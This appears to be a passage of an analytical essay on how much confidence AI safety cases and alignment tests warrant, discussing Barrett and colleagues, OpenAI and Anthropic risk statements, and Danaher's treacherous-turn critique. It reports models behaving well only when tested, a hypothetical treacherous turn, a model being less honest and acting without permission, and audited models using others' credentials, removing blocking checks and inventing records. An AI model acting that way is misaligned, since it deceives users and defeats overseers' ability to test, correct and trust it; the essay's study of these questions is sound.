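Shared causes of failure do more harm when a developer relies on one line of support to make up for the failure of another. Suppose each of the ten subclaims has two lines of support, either of which would be enough, and each line has a 5% chance of failing. If all the failures are independent, both lines for a subclaim fail only 0.25% of the time, and the probability that all ten subclaims are true rises from 60% with one line each to 97.5% with two. If the two lines for a subclaim always fail together, the probability stays at 60%. If two of the five percentage points come from a cause that would defeat both lines, the probability is about 81%.

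Barrett and colleagues suggest giving extra credit to two pieces of evidence only when the developer can argue that the two rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

### Putting numbers on a real safety case

Barrett and colleagues calculate confidence in the seven-day promise by two methods. They assume probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for its three subclaims, given the evidence, and add probabilities for four side-claims. Multiplying all seven gives a confidence of about 0.2. Adding up the doubts instead gives a total above 1, so that method guarantees no minimum level of confidence. To be 95% confident of the promise by either method, an evaluator would need to be about 99.3% confident of each of the seven components. They think this would be extremely difficult, and the promise is only a small part of the safety case.

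They state that multiplying the probabilities of claims and adding up the doubts about them both assume that the claims are independent. Multiplying does, but the sum of the doubts is an upper limit on the total doubt however the claims are related, so a cautious evaluator can use it without determining whether they are independent.

Both methods can also give a careful safety case a lower score than a careless one, because the calculated confidence falls whenever a developer writes down another uncertain assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby let evaluators raise the result by hand to correct for this. Barrett and colleagues use Bloomfield and Rushby's method but object that these adjustments are ad hoc. The evaluator could instead lower her confidence in the careless case, since an assumption is just as likely to be false when nobody has written it down.

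Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, a way of collecting estimates from a panel of experts, using language models as the experts. Other people could then repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But a repeatable procedure can still give wrong estimates, and models trained in similar ways may share the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using numerical confidence mainly for less critical systems, although a number would be most useful for the critical ones.

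### Looking for flaws in the argument

A developer can use the flaw formula to allow for a mistake in the argument, but can also look for the mistake. Barrett and colleagues call a possible reason to doubt some part of a safety case a defeater. Their checklist includes circular reasoning, such as citing a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question. It also includes changes of meaning, as when "uplift" is used more strictly at the top of the argument than at the bottom.

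Developers want their system to be safe and want to release it, so they are poorly placed to find defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend dividing the work as a trial does between defence and prosecution. The developers make the strongest case they can, then colleagues from outside the team try to break it, followed by people from outside the organisation. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. According to someone involved, the reviewers found it partly because they weren't strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

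Until someone has investigated a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. If the defeater proves correct, the developers have to change the system or the argument. Doubts they can't remove stay on record as residual doubts, and someone has to assess and accept the risk. The risk is hardest to assess for the dangers that matter most here. For example, if the doubt is whether the developer would notice a new kind of attack in time, the assessor has to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody can yet describe.

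Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should make us more confident than we were before anyone thought of it. That depends on what the earlier confidence allowed for. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident of a claim, and half of her 10% doubt comes from the possibility that staff would ignore the emergency procedure. If she learns that they would follow it, her confidence should rise to 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. If she had not thought of the possibility and had made no allowance for surprises, refuting it only returns her to 90%. A review that finds twenty serious defeaters is a reason to expect more, even if the developers fix all twenty.

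### What the developers claim

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, two months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. It calls for developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

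OpenAI's safety guidelines for training frontier AI cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to training, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, each with a veto. More reviewers should catch more mistakes, but managers at the same company may share reasons to want the training to continue, so they are no substitute for outside reviewers.

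In September, OpenAI was describing how developers should argue for safety and did not claim to have a finished argument. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases. It also says that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it uses several layers of protection in the hope that if one fails, the others will hold. How much safety this adds depends on whether the layers could fail for the same reasons.

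Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states a level of risk. In September 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment as "low", but it had called the risk "very low" for several earlier models. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It also called the risk "very low" for Opus 4.8, but said it was higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

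Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, bases its risk rating partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Comparing a new model with an old one is reasonable, but if Anthropic misjudged Fable 5, it may well have misjudged Opus 5 for the same reason.

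Like "implausible", "very low" can mean very different probabilities, and the risk can rise without the label changing, as the rating for Opus 4.8 shows. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the absence of a disaster so far doesn't help much in choosing between these probabilities. A year without a disaster is very likely whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 5%.

### What passing a test shows

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. Suppose that a safe system would pass a set of tests 99% of the time, and that an evaluator thinks beforehand that the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. How much she learns depends on how often an unsafe system would pass:

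| Chance that an unsafe system passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence in safety after a pass | Credence in safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 91% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66% | 2% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% | 9% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

An unsafe system might pass because the tests miss its faults, or because it detects the test and behaves in the way it predicts will satisfy the testers. The more likely this is, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1, and the weaker a pass is as evidence that the system is safe.

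She can still learn a lot from a failure. In the third row, nine unsafe systems in ten pass, yet a failure lowers her credence in safety from 50% to 9%. OpenAI acted on evidence of this kind when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press reports collected in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

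More testing helps only against some kinds of danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is safe, a 25% chance that it has ordinary faults that show up in half of all tests, and a 25% chance that it is unsafe but would behave well in every test. After it passes ten tests, ordinary faults are almost ruled out, and the probability that it is safe is about 67%. After it passes a thousand, the probability is still about 67%, because a safe system and an unsafe one that behaves well in every test would produce the same results.

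We can't assume that AI systems always behave better when they know that people are testing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that do a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative about this kind of behaviour. The result is much weaker evidence about a system that behaves well everywhere for now because it has a long-term plan, if such a system exists.

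### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar Danaher compares this reasoning with a debate about God. Atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good. A well-known example is a deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering seems pointless, so atheists conclude that it probably is, and that God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge. God may have a reason that we can't understand, so we can't infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems so.

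Danaher finds the same reasoning in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics proposed testing an AI system in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom answered that an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was too powerful for people to stop, which he called a treacherous turn. So we can't infer that an AI system is benevolent from the fact that it seems benevolent. In both debates, people protect a belief about a superior mind by saying that we can't infer its intentions from what we observe.

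The drawbacks of this protection may outweigh its benefits. Critics of sceptical theism imagine someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If she thinks that any suffering may serve a greater good beyond her understanding, she seems to have no way of knowing whether to help. Danaher thinks the idea of a treacherous turn could cause a similar paralysis about AI. If no amount of good behaviour can reassure us, even a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson may be behaving well only until it has a chance to turn on us. He says it isn't obvious that any evidence would convince Bostrom that an AI system was safe.

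Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. The suspicion may be absurd, like Hume's doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow, in which case we should go on trusting careful tests. Or it may be justified, in which case we should be far more worried than Bostrom and stop AI research altogether. Even the benefits of AI wouldn't reassure us then, since a system that helps us now might harm us later. Danaher accepts that AI may be dangerous, but he objects that the debate gives great weight to scenarios that are merely possible.

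If bad behaviour in a test would make us more confident that an AI system is dangerous, good behaviour must make us at least slightly less confident. Someone who becomes more worried whatever the result has inconsistent credences. So the possibility of a treacherous turn can make a pass almost useless as evidence of safety, but it can't by itself make a pass evidence of danger. If a dangerous system is as likely to pass as a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 1), a pass shouldn't change anyone's credence. Someone who thought the system only 1% likely to be dangerous should still think so, and Danaher's more alarming conclusion doesn't follow unless that person had other reasons for alarm.

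The same approach works for Watson. The mere possibility that it is deceiving us matters less than the probability that a quiz program has long-term goals and can pursue them, which is tiny. That probability is harder to dismiss for today's systems, because they plan over long tasks and OpenAI treats their ability to recognise tests as a practical problem. Unlike Hume's doubt, which applies equally to everything we have observed, doubt about an AI system depends on facts about that system that people can investigate.

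### Evidence that could still help

To tell a safe system from an unsafe one that passes the usual tests, researchers need evidence that one would probably produce more often than the other. OpenAI says it gets such evidence by watching how models behave during training and in real work, where there are fewer signs of an artificial test. It also gives models real conversations, with identifying details removed, and compares how different models continue from the same point. These methods cover a wider range of situations than a fixed set of tests, but rare failures may take a long time to appear.

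OpenAI also uses other AI agents as auditors. An auditor changes the task and the surroundings, sees how the model responds, and tries again, using a large amount of computing power. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

The system discussed earlier had a 67% chance of being safe after any number of ordinary tests. If an audit would expose 70% of the unsafe systems that pass those tests and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones, a clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and raises the probability of safety to 86%. The evaluator needs a reason to believe the 70% figure, which she can most obviously get by trying the audit on systems already known to be unsafe. She may have to repeat this check for each new model, because OpenAI warns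 that evidence good enough for one generation may not be enough for the next.

Other evidence doesn't depend on knowing a system's goals. Barrett and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system can be trusted not to cause harm from arguments that it couldn't cause harm or that outside controls would stop it. A system that lacks the skill to carry out a serious cyberattack is safe in that respect even if its good behaviour is insincere. But as systems become more capable, it gets harder to argue that they are unable to cause harm, and a developer that can no longer argue this has to rely more on controls, trust, or both.
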